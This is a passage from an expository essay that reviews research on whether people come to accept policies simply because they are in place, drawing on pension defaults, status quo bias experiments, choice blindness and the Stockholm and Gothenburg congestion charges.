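Given these assumptions, anyone who goes against the default must be a consistent chooser. Goldin and Reck apply this to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Before the change, when employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. Afterwards, when they had to opt out, 85.9% stayed in and 14.1% opted out. So 49.1% would join under either arrangement and 14.1% would stay out under either. These consistent choosers make up 63.2% of employees, and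 77.7% of them prefer to join. The other 36.8% of employees would follow whichever default they were given.

For the street, the same calculation treats residents who accept only one plan as the consistent choosers. They make up 70% of the town, and 40 of every 70, or 57%, favour the closure. The share who would accept either plan is 30%, the bottom of its range, because the fourth assumption implies that everyone accepts at least one plan.

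That assumption is much easier to believe about pensions. An employee who joined when she had to sign up, but left when the company enrolled her, would be behaving very oddly. Goldin and Reck call such people *frame-defiers*. But a resident who rejects both a closure and a widening may only want her old street back, so a town could contain many such residents. If we drop the fourth assumption but keep the others, 57% becomes a minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 100%, which is what the table gives if nobody accepts only the widening.

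The first assumption raises a deeper problem, because part of the objection to treating acceptance after a change as evidence for it is that the change shapes what people prefer. Even a default can shape preferences. *Default pull* describes a 1998 experiment by Korobkin in which law students advised clients in imaginary contract negotiations, and the default terms influenced which terms the students preferred. Goldin and Reck find it hard to imagine that the way an employer organises enrolment would change how much its employees want to save. That seems reasonable for a form that people fill in during their first week, but residents walk down their street every day, so it has far more opportunity to change their tastes.

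The third assumption fails if some other bias leads people to the same mistake under both defaults. For example, young and low-paid employees were the least likely to want the pension, which might reflect impatience. Goldin and Reck found a more reassuring explanation. Employees kept the company's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups least interested in joining were also the most likely to leave before then.

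### Why consistent choosers may differ from everyone else

Suppose the council learns that 57% of consistent residents favour the closure. The either-way accepters might not divide in the same way, even if they had a settled preference. Goldin and Reck describe two reasons why. Resistance to defaults may be correlated with education or experience, which also affect what people want. Or people may override a default only when they care enough, and those who prefer one option may tend to care more than those who prefer the other. For example, a resident whose child was hit by a car will have a firm opinion about traffic whatever the council builds, and will probably favour the closure.

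There is evidence for the first reason. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities* (2021) reports experiments in which nudges had more effect on the choices of people with lower socioeconomic status, less financial literacy and weaker numeracy. In the pension data, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and they were also much keener to join.

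How much this matters depends on what we assume about the people who followed the default:

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They resemble consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They resemble consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
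| Employees override the default only when enough is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The last three estimates for the whole company are fairly close, because almost two thirds of its employees were consistent. The estimates for the people who followed the default range from 56% to 78%, and these are the people who matter in a dispute about either-way accepters.

Goldin and Reck also suggest varying how easily people can resist the default. In their invented example about sharing personal data, an intervention such as giving customers more time raises the proportion of consistent choosers from 75% to 95%. The proportion who consistently agree to share their data rises only from 40% to 45%. So a quarter of the 20% of customers who became consistent want to share their data, compared with just over half of those who were consistent from the start. A council could try something similar by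 giving a random half of residents an afternoon to go through the injury figures with a traffic engineer.

Researchers can check the extrapolation when a third group makes the same choice with no default. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) does this with data from an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, in which about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. When the default was an appointment already booked, 30.3% chose to remain unvaccinated, compared with 34.2% when the default was no appointment. Goldin and Reck's simplest method, which assumes that everyone resembles the consistent choosers, predicts that 31.5% would remain unvaccinated with no default, while the actual figure was 33.5%.

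An error of two points is about half the default's effect, which was only about four points. Taken at face value, the figures imply that about 82% of the people swayed by the default preferred to remain unvaccinated, whereas the method predicts 31.5%. The 82% is very uncertain because, with about 200 people in each group, chance could easily shift any of the three results by three points. When the analysts redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times, the no-default result fell between the two default results in only 2,743 of the draws. The paper's own method, which uses how quickly people answered to estimate how strongly they felt, predicted 33.8% and was the most accurate of three methods in 57% of the draws.

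In a later paper, *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) conclude that a planner cannot find the best policy for such people without knowing whether they follow a default because they prefer it or by mistake. Depending on the answer, the planner should either choose the default that the fewest people will leave or push everyone to make an active choice. Similarly, a council that finds many people would accept either change should hesitate to disturb them if they have grown fond of what they have, but should ask them to look again if they have stopped noticing that their street is bad.

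### Where the two totals could come from

All these calculations require two acceptance rates, and the council has measured only one. The cleanest way to get both would be to assign the plans at random. If 200 similar towns were randomly assigned either to close their main streets or to widen them, surveys a year later would give a fair estimate of acceptance of each plan in towns of that kind. Governments rarely make such decisions at random, so most randomised studies use questionnaires, imaginary policies or small stakes, and people may respond to these differently than to a real change on their own street. The pension study is a useful compromise because it compares employees hired before the company changed its default with similar employees hired after.

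Close referendums can assign closures almost at random. Towns where a closure passed by a few votes should resemble those where it failed by a few, so comparing them identifies the effect of passing the measure. But the estimate is only for evenly divided towns, and the effect might be different in a town where 80% opposed the plan. A more serious problem is that a defeated closure usually leaves the street as it was, so the comparison is between a closure and no change unless the ballot offered a widening as the alternative.

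Many places adopt the same policy at different dates, so researchers can estimate how much a street closure itself changed attitudes by comparing opinion in towns that have already closed their streets with opinion in towns that will do so later. This assumes that opinion in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which fails if a town closes its street because opinion there is already shifting. McGill University (2019) reports this concern about a study that linked the legalisation of same-sex marriage in American states to a decline in anti-gay bias. The researchers had some evidence that the laws changed attitudes, but thought changing attitudes might also have led to the laws. Surveys from the years before each change can show whether opinion was already moving. Even a successful study would give only the closure total. To estimate the total for widening, the critic would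 need another set of towns that widened their streets at different dates.

Failing that, the council could look for a town that widened its street and closely resembles its own in size, traffic, income and politics. It could use that town's acceptance rate as an estimate of the missing total, provided that the towns don't differ in some unmeasured way that affects acceptance. They probably do, because something led one to close its street and the other to widen it. If towns full of keen walkers close their streets and towns full of keen drivers widen theirs, 70% may accept the result in each, even though neither town would have accepted the other's change. The same doubt applies to the Californian electricity customers in Bostrom and Ord's example.

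A reversal can provide both answers from the same person, which none of these comparisons can do. If a town closes its street for two years and then widens it for two, a surveyor who interviews the same residents each time can count the four types. Medical researchers call this a cross-over study, and Zhang and Richardson mention it as a way to learn more than an ordinary trial can reveal. The risk is that the first change affects how people judge the second. After two quiet years, residents won't judge the widening as they would have if it had come first. Goldin and Reck note the same risk when people face one default and then the other. If half the towns widened their streets first and closed them later, researchers could see how much the order matters, but it would still affect each person's answers.

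The cheapest method is to ask people to predict their own reactions: "If the council closed the street, would you be willing, a year later, to keep it closed? What if it widened the street?" Everyone answers both questions, so the replies again divide into four types, but these are types of forecast and may be wrong. People who oppose a road charge and later support it have presumably mispredicted their own attitude, and some of the Dutch neighbours who talked to van Wee and colleagues couldn't say what they would think of the opposite change. If the council closes the street, it can compare residents' forecasts with what they say a year later. If 50% predicted that they would accept the closure and 70% did, the forecasts were 20 points too low. Adding 20 points to the forecast for the widening would mean guessing that people misjudge both plans equally.

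Any uncertainty about the missing total widens the range for the either-way share. If the closure total is 70% and the council knows only that the widening total is between 50% and 70%, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The research on congestion charges and drug laws in later sections is limited in a similar way.

### Which changes governments make and keep

Except for the coin toss, all the methods that rely on real policies can be biased in the same way. Governments tend to make changes that they expect people to accept, and to repeal those that people refuse to accept. The policies that last long enough for a surveyor to study are therefore more likely to be accepted than changes chosen at random.

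Suppose 100 towns are considering closing their main streets, and most residents would come to accept a closure in 50 of them. The councils have some idea of what residents want, so they close the street in 40 of those 50 towns and in only 10 of the others. Within five years, angry voters force eight of those 10 to reopen their streets. A researcher who then visits the 42 streets that are still closed finds that most residents accept the closure in 40 of them, or 95%. If all 100 towns had closed their streets, the figure would have been 50%.

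| Stage | Closures that residents accept | Closures that they don't | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 towns, if every one closed its street | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Streets that councils actually closed | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Streets still closed after five years | 40 | 2 | 95% |

This selection favors the supporters of closures, but it can also favor the critic. Suppose another 100 towns of the same kind consider widening their streets, with the same results. The researcher finds 95% acceptance of closures and 95% acceptance of widenings. If she treats these as the totals for all such towns, she will calculate from the formula that at least 90% of towns would accept either plan. The real totals are 50% for each plan, so it's possible that no town would accept both. The towns look willing to accept either plan because the councils mostly gave them changes they would accept and reversed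 most of the others.

The steady rise in support across the transport studies that van Wee and colleagues collected may be partly due to this selection. If a council ends a failed trial after three months, researchers are less likely to survey people about it the following year.

Researchers can reduce the bias by starting from a list of proposals instead of existing policies, and following every proposal, including those that councils dropped or repealed. For a repealed policy, the relevant survey is the last one before the repeal. Researchers can also look for changes that a government made without much regard to local opinion, such as those that a court or a national law imposed on every town. Sweden's switch to driving on the right is a valuable case because the government went ahead despite the referendum. Even there, politicians may have correctly expected the public to accept the change,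 and might have dropped the plan if they had expected lasting anger.

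## Experiments on why people accept what is put in place

A survey of existing policies covers only the changes that governments chose to make and keep. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having some people face or expect one outcome and others the opposite. But participants usually just read a description of the outcome and don't live with it for a year.

### A likely president and a likely tuition bill

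*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. Each questionnaire began with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had called the last four elections correctly. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

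Among people who supported a party, ratings tended to rise and fall with the forecast. Republicans rated each candidate higher when his victory looked more likely. Democrats rated a Gore presidency lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush higher as his chances rose, but this trend was weak enough to be chance (p = .07). People with no party showed no clear trend, perhaps because they cared less about who won.

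The forecast affected ratings of Bush and Gore far less than party did. Partial eta squared measures the share of variation that one factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Calculated from the published test statistics, it is about 4% for the forecast and 42% for party in ratings of Bush, and about 6% and 39% in ratings of Gore.

A forecast of votes also tells people what their neighbours think, which might itself sway them. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 203 Stanford students, who read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or small change in tuition fees. Some read about an increase and others about a decrease. Students rated a very large change as more desirable when it was more likely, whether fees were going up or down. Ratings of small changes showed no such trend.

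This experiment resembles a symmetry test because each student was randomly assigned to consider one of two opposite changes. As the critic would expect, students viewed a change in either direction more favorably when it was likely. But they rated decreases as far more desirable than increases. By the same measure, the direction of the change explains about 60% of the variation, while the combined effect of likelihood and size explains about 6%.

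A real increase might have moved opinion further. When the researchers tested the wording on 183 other students, those who read "80%" rated the change's likelihood at only 6.0 out of 9, compared with 4.3 for those who read "20%". Students were also rating a change that had not happened, and nobody asked whether they would be willing to keep the new fees after paying them.

### The same arrangement, current or proposed

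The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall proposed that people treat the mere existence of something as a sign that it is good, a tendency they call *existence bias*. To test this, they and a colleague described the same arrangement to some people as current and to others as a proposal. In one experiment, published in 2009, students read about the number of credit hours required for a degree and thought better of whichever number they were told was already in force.

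That result has not always replicated. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, adapted the credit-hours materials for 137 students. Some read that the university required 32 hours and might switch to 38, and others read the reverse. The students did not prefer the existing requirement, and the two groups' average ratings differed by less than a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale.

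The same researchers did find a preference for the status quo in two other experiments:

- 111 students read about two candidates for a city council, one of whom the researchers had picked at random to be the incumbent. Average preference shifted by 0.75 points on a nine-point scale towards whichever man held the seat.
- 130 students read that their city currently either allowed or banned billboards. Average preference shifted by 0.92 points towards the law they believed was in force.

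Both shifts are about half a standard deviation or slightly less, a moderate effect. Students also said that a change would need more and stronger reasons than keeping things as they were. Across seven samples totaling 535 people, this difference in standards averaged 0.69 standard deviations. In the council experiment, students who could choose five questions to ask put an average of 2.9 to the challenger and 2.1 to the incumbent. They did not prefer unflattering questions about the challenger to flattering ones, so they seem to have been checking him more carefully rather than simply looking for reasons to reject him.

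After giving their first opinion, students in the billboard experiment read a table of eight considerations that favoured the existing law, favoured the alternative or were evenly split. When the evidence was evenly split, preferences differed by 1.8 points depending on which law was in force. When it favoured the alternative, which law was in force made no detectable difference. The test for whether the effect depended on the evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). If the pattern is real, people favour an existing arrangement when the evidence is balanced, but not when it supports the alternative. Residents would then accept a bad street plan less readily than a good one, at least where they can see the evidence.

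Describing something as established can also affect opinion on more serious subjects. *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a researcher's blog post, reports that Crandall and colleagues found more acceptance of torture when they described it as something soldiers had already done than when they described it as new. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling*, Americans who read about a travel pass framed as the status quo rated it as more important than a control group did, and as less unfair on four of five statements.

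Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall found that people also tend to assume that something is better if it has existed for longer. *Longer is Better?*, their University of Arkansas paper, suggests that this could lend legitimacy to practices that don't deserve it. Acceptance of a street plan could therefore keep growing for years without anyone learning more about it.

In the two studies reported in *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016), people who dislike change tended to favour what was established, while people who are comfortable with change rated long-standing or common things less favourably. The second group resembles the frame-defiers, whom Goldin and Reck had to assume did not exist. If a sample contains both kinds of people, their reactions can cancel out, so an average shift of zero doesn't prove that the status quo influenced nobody.

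The evidence is firmer for choices than for opinions. In 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people choose an option more often when it is described as the current one. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of their scenarios with two samples of just over 300 Americans, following plans published in advance. It found the bias in three: dividing a road safety budget, investing money and choosing a college job. In the budget scenario, the odds of choosing any given split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current split as when another one was.

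The fourth scenario was about the colour of a new car. The original study had found a bias for every colour, but the replication found no consistent effect. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people can change a colour order without cost or risk, whereas a new job might mean moving house and could turn out badly. If so, the effect measured in the other scenarios may partly reflect reasonable caution.

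A 1993 study of car insurance in two American states, cited by Xiao and colleagues, gives the critic stronger support. In Pennsylvania, drivers had the full right to sue unless they gave up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, drivers had a limited right unless they paid more for the full one, and 80% kept the limited right. If drivers in the two states were otherwise alike, the Fréchet bounds imply that between 55% and 75% would have kept whichever arrangement they were given. But a driver may keep an insurance plan because she has hardly thought about it, which is a weaker attitude than being willing to keep a street closed after walking down it for a year.

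### The days before and after a real change

Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* looks at the moment when something people expect becomes real. Two of its three studies, on bottled water in San Francisco and smoking in Ontario, have already come up. According to the Association for Psychological Science, San Franciscans surveyed after the bottled water ban saw it as less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights than those surveyed before it. Laurin recruited different people for the two surveys through Facebook advertisements, so the groups may not have been alike. The Ontario study avoided this problem by questioning the same 248 smokers twice.

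For the third study, Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, again shortly before his inauguration in January 2017, and again in the three days after it. She registered the design and analysis in advance. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that people were nearly twice as likely to become more positive after the inauguration as to become more negative. The ratio could have been that high even if most people's views didn't change, for example, if 30% became more positive, 16% became more negative and 54% stayed the same.

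Laurin tried to separate rationalization from the simpler possibility that people liked what they saw. Three days is too short to experience the effects of most policies, and she also asked whether people had recently learned anything that changed their opinion. Those who said no still came to view Trump more favorably, as did people who had wanted another president and people who thought he performed badly at the inauguration. This shift was associated with an increase in how real the presidency felt to them.

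These checks make rationalization a plausible explanation but don't prove it. People may not notice what has influenced them, and an inauguration brings ceremony and respectful news coverage as well as a new president. Feeling that the presidency was real may have made people more positive, or something else that week may have caused both the feeling and the more positive views. The laboratory experiments have fewer rival explanations, but their events are less real.

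All three studies also observed only one direction of change. Nobody could interview San Franciscans the week after their city rejected the bottle ban, or Americans the week after Hillary Clinton took office, because neither event happened. Even if people would have warmed to Clinton just as much, they might not have ended up accepting her equally, as with the street plans that each gained twenty points.

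People can also respond to an unwelcome outcome by questioning it instead of finding merit in it. Marrissa Grant and colleagues studied opinion around the 2020 election between Trump and Joe Biden. As evidence accumulated that Biden had won, Republicans became less likely to see the election as legitimate (reported in PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith*, 2022). They were judging the vote rather than Biden himself, so this doesn't directly contradict Laurin's result.

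### When people resist a change

Psychologists call the opposite response *reactance*, the tendency to value a freedom more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalize a restriction that is certain and resist one that might not take effect.

In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more, another read that the lower limits would definitely come into force, and a third read that they would come into force if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students told that the limits were certain viewed them more favourably, and those told that they were likely viewed them less favourably, though the second difference was just short of statistical significance in the whole sample.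 Among frequent drivers, both effects were clear and about equally large (0.41 and −0.40 in standardized units), while infrequent drivers showed neither effect.

The second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. People cared less about using a phone at the wheel when the American ban was certain to pass, but more when it was only likely to pass, even if the chance of defeat was quite small. News of an Indian ban had neither effect. This counts against the idea that people simply took the certainty of a ban as a sign that experts agreed on it, since they could have drawn the same conclusion about an Indian ban.

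These experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Their results are also hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which students viewed a large fee increase more favorably as its likelihood rose from 20% to 80%, although it was never certain. One possible explanation is that Kay and colleagues compared different levels of likelihood and had no group that read nothing about a change. Students might have resented the increase at every level, but less at 80%. Another possible explanation is that people resist restrictions on what they may do more than they resist higher bills.

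Laurin and colleagues also expect that certainty won't always lead people to rationalize a change. They doubt that people would rationalize an announcement that the American government would arrange all marriages, however final it was. Whether people believe a law is final may matter more than its legal status. In 2020, many Republicans may have thought that the courts could still overturn the election result. That would be consistent with their resistance to it, but the study of that election didn't test this explanation.

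Permanence seems to have a similar effect on small personal choices. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, had photography students make two prints and give one up. Some could change their minds over the following days and others could not. Those who could not liked their print more than those who could. People asked to predict how they would feel did not foresee this.

If a council closes a street permanently, residents may grow fonder of it because they can't change it, whether or not the plan is good. Permanence would then help good and bad plans alike, as the catchy slogans did in the widening campaign. Acceptance of a trial closure would be better evidence that the plan is good, but a trial would also give a good plan more chance to fail.

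### Defending an opinion one never gave

In the experiments described so far, each person saw only one version of events. Swedish researchers have found a way to get both sides of an argument from the same person. They ask people for their opinions, secretly reverse some of the answers, and then ask them to explain the reversed answers. Failure to notice the switch is called *choice blindness*.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a conjuring trick to reverse two of the statements each person had rated. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

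In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues altered voters' answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions during a Swedish election campaign, so that each person's overall score switched from one side to the other. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered score as their own. Afterwards, up to 48% were willing to consider voting for the other coalition. That is much weaker than actually voting for it, and the researchers asked immediately after the manipulation.

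In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered participants' answers to political questions in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. In the first, participants corrected about half of the alterations. A week later, their opinions were still shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so among people who had given arguments for those answers than among people who had only confirmed them. The second experiment replicated these findings.

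The effect on votes has been less reliable. In *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions* (Rieznik et al., 2017), people in Argentina also accepted reversed versions of their political answers, but their voting intentions didn't change. They were less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the switch.

The most useful finding for the critic is that people can give sincere reasons for either side. Howard gave some weight to whether a person can defend her new values with reasons of her own. But choice blindness suggests that if a resident can give reasons for liking the closed street, that is weak evidence that those reasons led her to like it.

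This doesn't show that most residents would have accepted either decision. The trick works by making people believe they chose the answer themselves, whereas residents know the council chose the street. People also spotted many of the switches, and a survey answer is easier to reverse than a daily journey. Someone who spends an extra fifteen minutes in traffic each morning is regularly reminded of what she dislikes about the closure.

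People also seem to find rationalizing harder when they can notice themselves doing it. UBC Magic Lab's *Rationalization*, a page from Laurin's research group, attributes this to the self-deception involved. A council could therefore tell residents about these experiments before surveying them, though nobody knows how much that would change their answers.

### From average ratings to acceptance

Most of these experiments report a change in an average, while the critic's claim is about how many people would accept each outcome. An average shift of 0.92 points on the billboard scale could mean that every student moved by a little less than a point, or that about one student in nine moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move.

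The billboard figures also show that a clear shift in opinion can fall far short of full acceptance. Before students saw any evidence, their average rating was 4.73 when billboards were banned and 5.65 when they were allowed, on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring a ban) to 9 (strongly favouring billboards). If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 55% of students preferred the ban when billboards were banned, and about 62% preferred billboards when they were allowed. The share who would prefer whichever law was in force would then be somewhere between 17% and 55%.

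Acceptance could be higher than these figures, because a student who prefers billboards might still be willing to live with a ban. But the 0.92-point shift does not show that students would accept whatever is put in place.

To see how such a shift changes *b* and *w*, the chances that a town accepts the better and the worse plan, suppose residents rate their street from 1 to 9 and accept it if they rate it above 5. Ratings within each town follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, close to the 2.1 in the billboard experiment. Town averages have a standard deviation of 1. As before, a town accepts a plan if at least 70% of its residents do, which requires an average rating of about 6.05.

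In each row of the table, every plan gains the same number of points once it is in place. Without those points, the better plan would average 6 and the worse plan 4 in the first three rows, and 5.25 and 4.75 in the last three.

| Gap in ratings between better and worse plans | Points added by being in place | b | w | Probability that an accepted plan is the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 48% | 2% | 96% |
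| 2 points | 0.9 | 80% | 13% | 86% |
| 2 points | 2 | 97% | 48% | 67% |
| Half a point | 0 | 21% | 10% | 69% |
| Half a point | 0.9 | 54% | 35% | 61% |
| Half a point | 2 | 89% | 76% | 54% |

A boost of the size found in the billboard experiment weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. The gap matters at least as much. If residents clearly prefer good streets to bad ones, acceptance remains strong evidence despite the boost. If they barely notice the difference, acceptance is weak evidence even without the boost, and if they don't notice it at all, *b* equals *w* whatever the boost.

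The experiments are much more informative about the boost than about the gap. The voters and students in Kay and colleagues' studies had strong preferences, but a preference for Bush or for lower fees doesn't show which outcome was better. To estimate the gap, researchers would need to let people live with good and bad versions of the same change and ask about both. The billboard experiment came closest by varying the evidence, but its students read about the law for only a few minutes and never lived under it.

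## Congestion charges: how much support came from the charge being in place

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into the busy part of a city at busy times. Most participants in the experiments on rationalization judged changes they had only read about, but people have lived with congestion charges for years, and researchers have surveyed them before and after. Stockholm is the most useful case because it introduced its charge, removed it and brought it back within twenty months, while pollsters kept asking about it.

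### Stockholm's charge, on and off

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The Social Democrats then agreed to a full-scale trial because the Green Party demanded one in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, Eliasson (2014) analysed six surveys in which between 1,600 and about 3,000 people said how they would vote on the congestion charge. Among those with an opinion, support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the trial.

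The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday between 6.30 and 18.30, up to €6 a day. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, report that traffic across the ring was 28% lower in January than a year earlier, then settled at about 21% lower.

In September, with the charge switched off, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep it. The centre-right parties that won the elections held at the same time had opposed the charge but promised to respect the result. They brought it back in August 2007 and earmarked the revenue for roads. Streetsblog's *Swedish Support for Congestion Charge at All Time High* (2007) describes a poll taken while the charge was off, in which 67% of 1,021 people said the decision to reintroduce it was good.

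| When people were asked | Was the charge in force? | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Not yet | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | Not yet | 34% |
| April 2006 | Yes | 53% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | No, switched off after 31 July | 53% |
| Poll reported on 6 March 2007 | No | 67% |
| December 2007 | Yes | 65% |
| 2010 | Yes | 67% |
| 2011 | Yes | 68% |

Small differences between these figures mean little, because polls by different organisations varied a lot. Streetsblog's *Cure for Stockholm's Traffic Syndrome* (2006) cites a survey from 10 March 2006 in which 44% were in favour and 47% against. In a poll for the Green Party that May, 62% planned to vote to keep the charge, nine points more than did so in September.

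### What tolls and beliefs leave unexplained

Growing belief that the charge worked seems to explain little of the rise in support. At any given time, people who thought the charge reduced congestion were much more likely to support it, but Eliasson found that these beliefs hardly changed over the period as a whole. In 2005, 19% of people expected the charge to reduce congestion a lot, and in 2011, 22% thought it had done so. Even if those three extra points were all opponents who had become supporters, they would account for only three of the 34 points by which support rose. Support also rose within groups that held the same belief. Among those who saw "some benefits", it went from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%.

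Beliefs about the benefits may have mattered more at the start than later. The share of people who saw large benefits rose by 12 points between 2005 and 2006, while support rose by 19. Over the next year, support rose another 12 points, but beliefs did not change.

Self-interest doesn't explain the rise either. People who paid more were always less favourable, but support grew in every group:

| How often people paid, or would have paid | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2011 |
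|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car in the household | 68% | 62% | 77% | 83% |
| Had a car but never paid | 47% | 32% | 53% | 69% |
| Sometimes | 29% | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| Often | 21% | 15% | 30% | 53% |

Support among frequent payers may have risen partly because the group's membership changed. Before the trial, the group consisted of people whose existing habits would have cost them a lot. Afterwards, it consisted of people who actually paid often, and the drivers who most disliked paying had a reason to leave it. But those drivers would then have joined the groups that paid less, where support also rose.

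Other events may also have raised support. Between the surveys of April 2006 and December 2007, voters approved the charge, its former opponents adopted it, and the revenue went to roads, which may have reassured drivers that the charge wasn't an attack on them. Eliasson thinks these events helped turn a moral quarrel into a technical question. A simple comparison of opinion before and after would count any support they added as an effect of the charge being in place.

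Many people seem to have forgotten that they changed their minds. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents were intending yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13% said so about 2006. Eliasson concludes that more than half of the change went unnoticed, but people reported it at the time, so "forgotten" may be more accurate. The surveys used different samples, so the exact share is uncertain. However, the yes vote had risen by 19 points with the undecided included, so at least 19% of people must have become more positive. If the samples are comparable, at least three in ten of those people had forgotten it by 2007.

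### Gothenburg and the unexplained remainder

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013, which gave researchers a chance to plan their questions in advance. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) used postal surveys from before and after the charge began to divide the rise in support among several possible causes. These included costs and benefits that differed from what people expected, the use of the revenue, a new way of thinking about the charge, and changes in attitudes to the environment, fairness and taxes.

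This example uses invented numbers to show how a rise in support can be divided among its causes. Suppose people who think the charge cuts queues are 40 percentage points more likely to support it, and the share who think so rises by 5 points. That change in belief then accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 points of the rise in support. Analysts repeat the calculation for every cause they have measured and see how much of the rise is left unexplained.

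Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton conclude that status quo bias was the main reason support rose. Some of the other causes contributed, but none of the rise came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

Two surveys of one city can't measure status quo bias directly. Everyone in the first survey lived without the charge and everyone in the second with it, so the effect of the charge being the status quo can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed across the city that year. Researchers have to infer the bias from the change in support that measured causes don't explain, and they can't distinguish it from an unmeasured cause, such as relief that the payment system worked.

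Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, make this inference with a different model. It gives each person a score based on how often they pay and on their general attitudes towards the environment, taxes, equality and pricing. Four thresholds divide the scores, allowing for some randomness, into five answers from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". In Gothenburg, the attitudes had much the same influence on people's votes in November 2012 and November 2013, but all four thresholds fell. The one between "undecided" and "probably yes" dropped from 0.91 to 0.28, so for people with the same score, the odds of a yes answer were almost twice as high once the charge was in force. Overall support rose from 33% to 50%.

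Hess and Börjesson call this shift status quo acceptance. But anything that made people generally more favourable would also lower the thresholds. Each survey used a new sample, so nobody followed the same people to see what they had learned. The question also covered both the charge and the transport projects it would pay for, so the shift may partly reflect changing views of those projects.

They also compared Gothenburg with Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, and found that the same attitudes influenced people's votes in broadly similar ways. The level of support differed most. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues, 2014) reports that support in 2011 was 68% in Stockholm, 36% in Helsinki and 32% in Lyon. After adjustment for attitudes, car ownership and tolls, the odds of a more favourable answer were still about 2.9 times as high in Stockholm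 as in Helsinki, and four times as high as in Lyon.

These figures are the critic's best evidence in this field. In Lyon, 68% of people with an opinion would have voted against a charge, and in Stockholm, 68% would have voted to keep theirs. The Californian electricity customers likewise mostly preferred whichever service they had. If the two cities were otherwise alike, at least 36% of people would prefer whichever arrangement was in force. However, Stockholmers were asked about abolishing a charge and people in Lyon about introducing one, and the wording alone may have made both groups more cautious about change.

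Lyon's history also shows that a toll does not win people over just by being in place. In 1997, the city began charging drivers on a new section of its ring road and rearranged other roads to steer traffic onto it. Protesters held weekly demonstrations and stopped drivers from paying, and some destroyed the barriers. The local authority took over the road and cut the toll drastically.

### What people could have learned

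Even if most people's beliefs about congestion stayed the same, they may have learned how the charge affected their own lives. Drivers' accounts of their habits in spring 2006 implied that they had cut their trips across the ring by 5% to 10%, but traffic counts suggested that private trips had fallen by about 30%. So drivers did not notice roughly three quarters of the reduction they had made. Someone who had dreaded rearranging her life around the charge might have been pleasantly surprised to notice so little change.

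*Development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, by Winslott-Hiselius and colleagues (2009), supports this explanation. It suggests that attitudes changed because people learned from experience how the charge affected their own well-being, and not mainly because they better understood its effects on the city. In Gothenburg, according to Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017), affected residents were as satisfied with their travel after the charge as before. Attitudes improved both among those who changed how they travelled and among those who paid.

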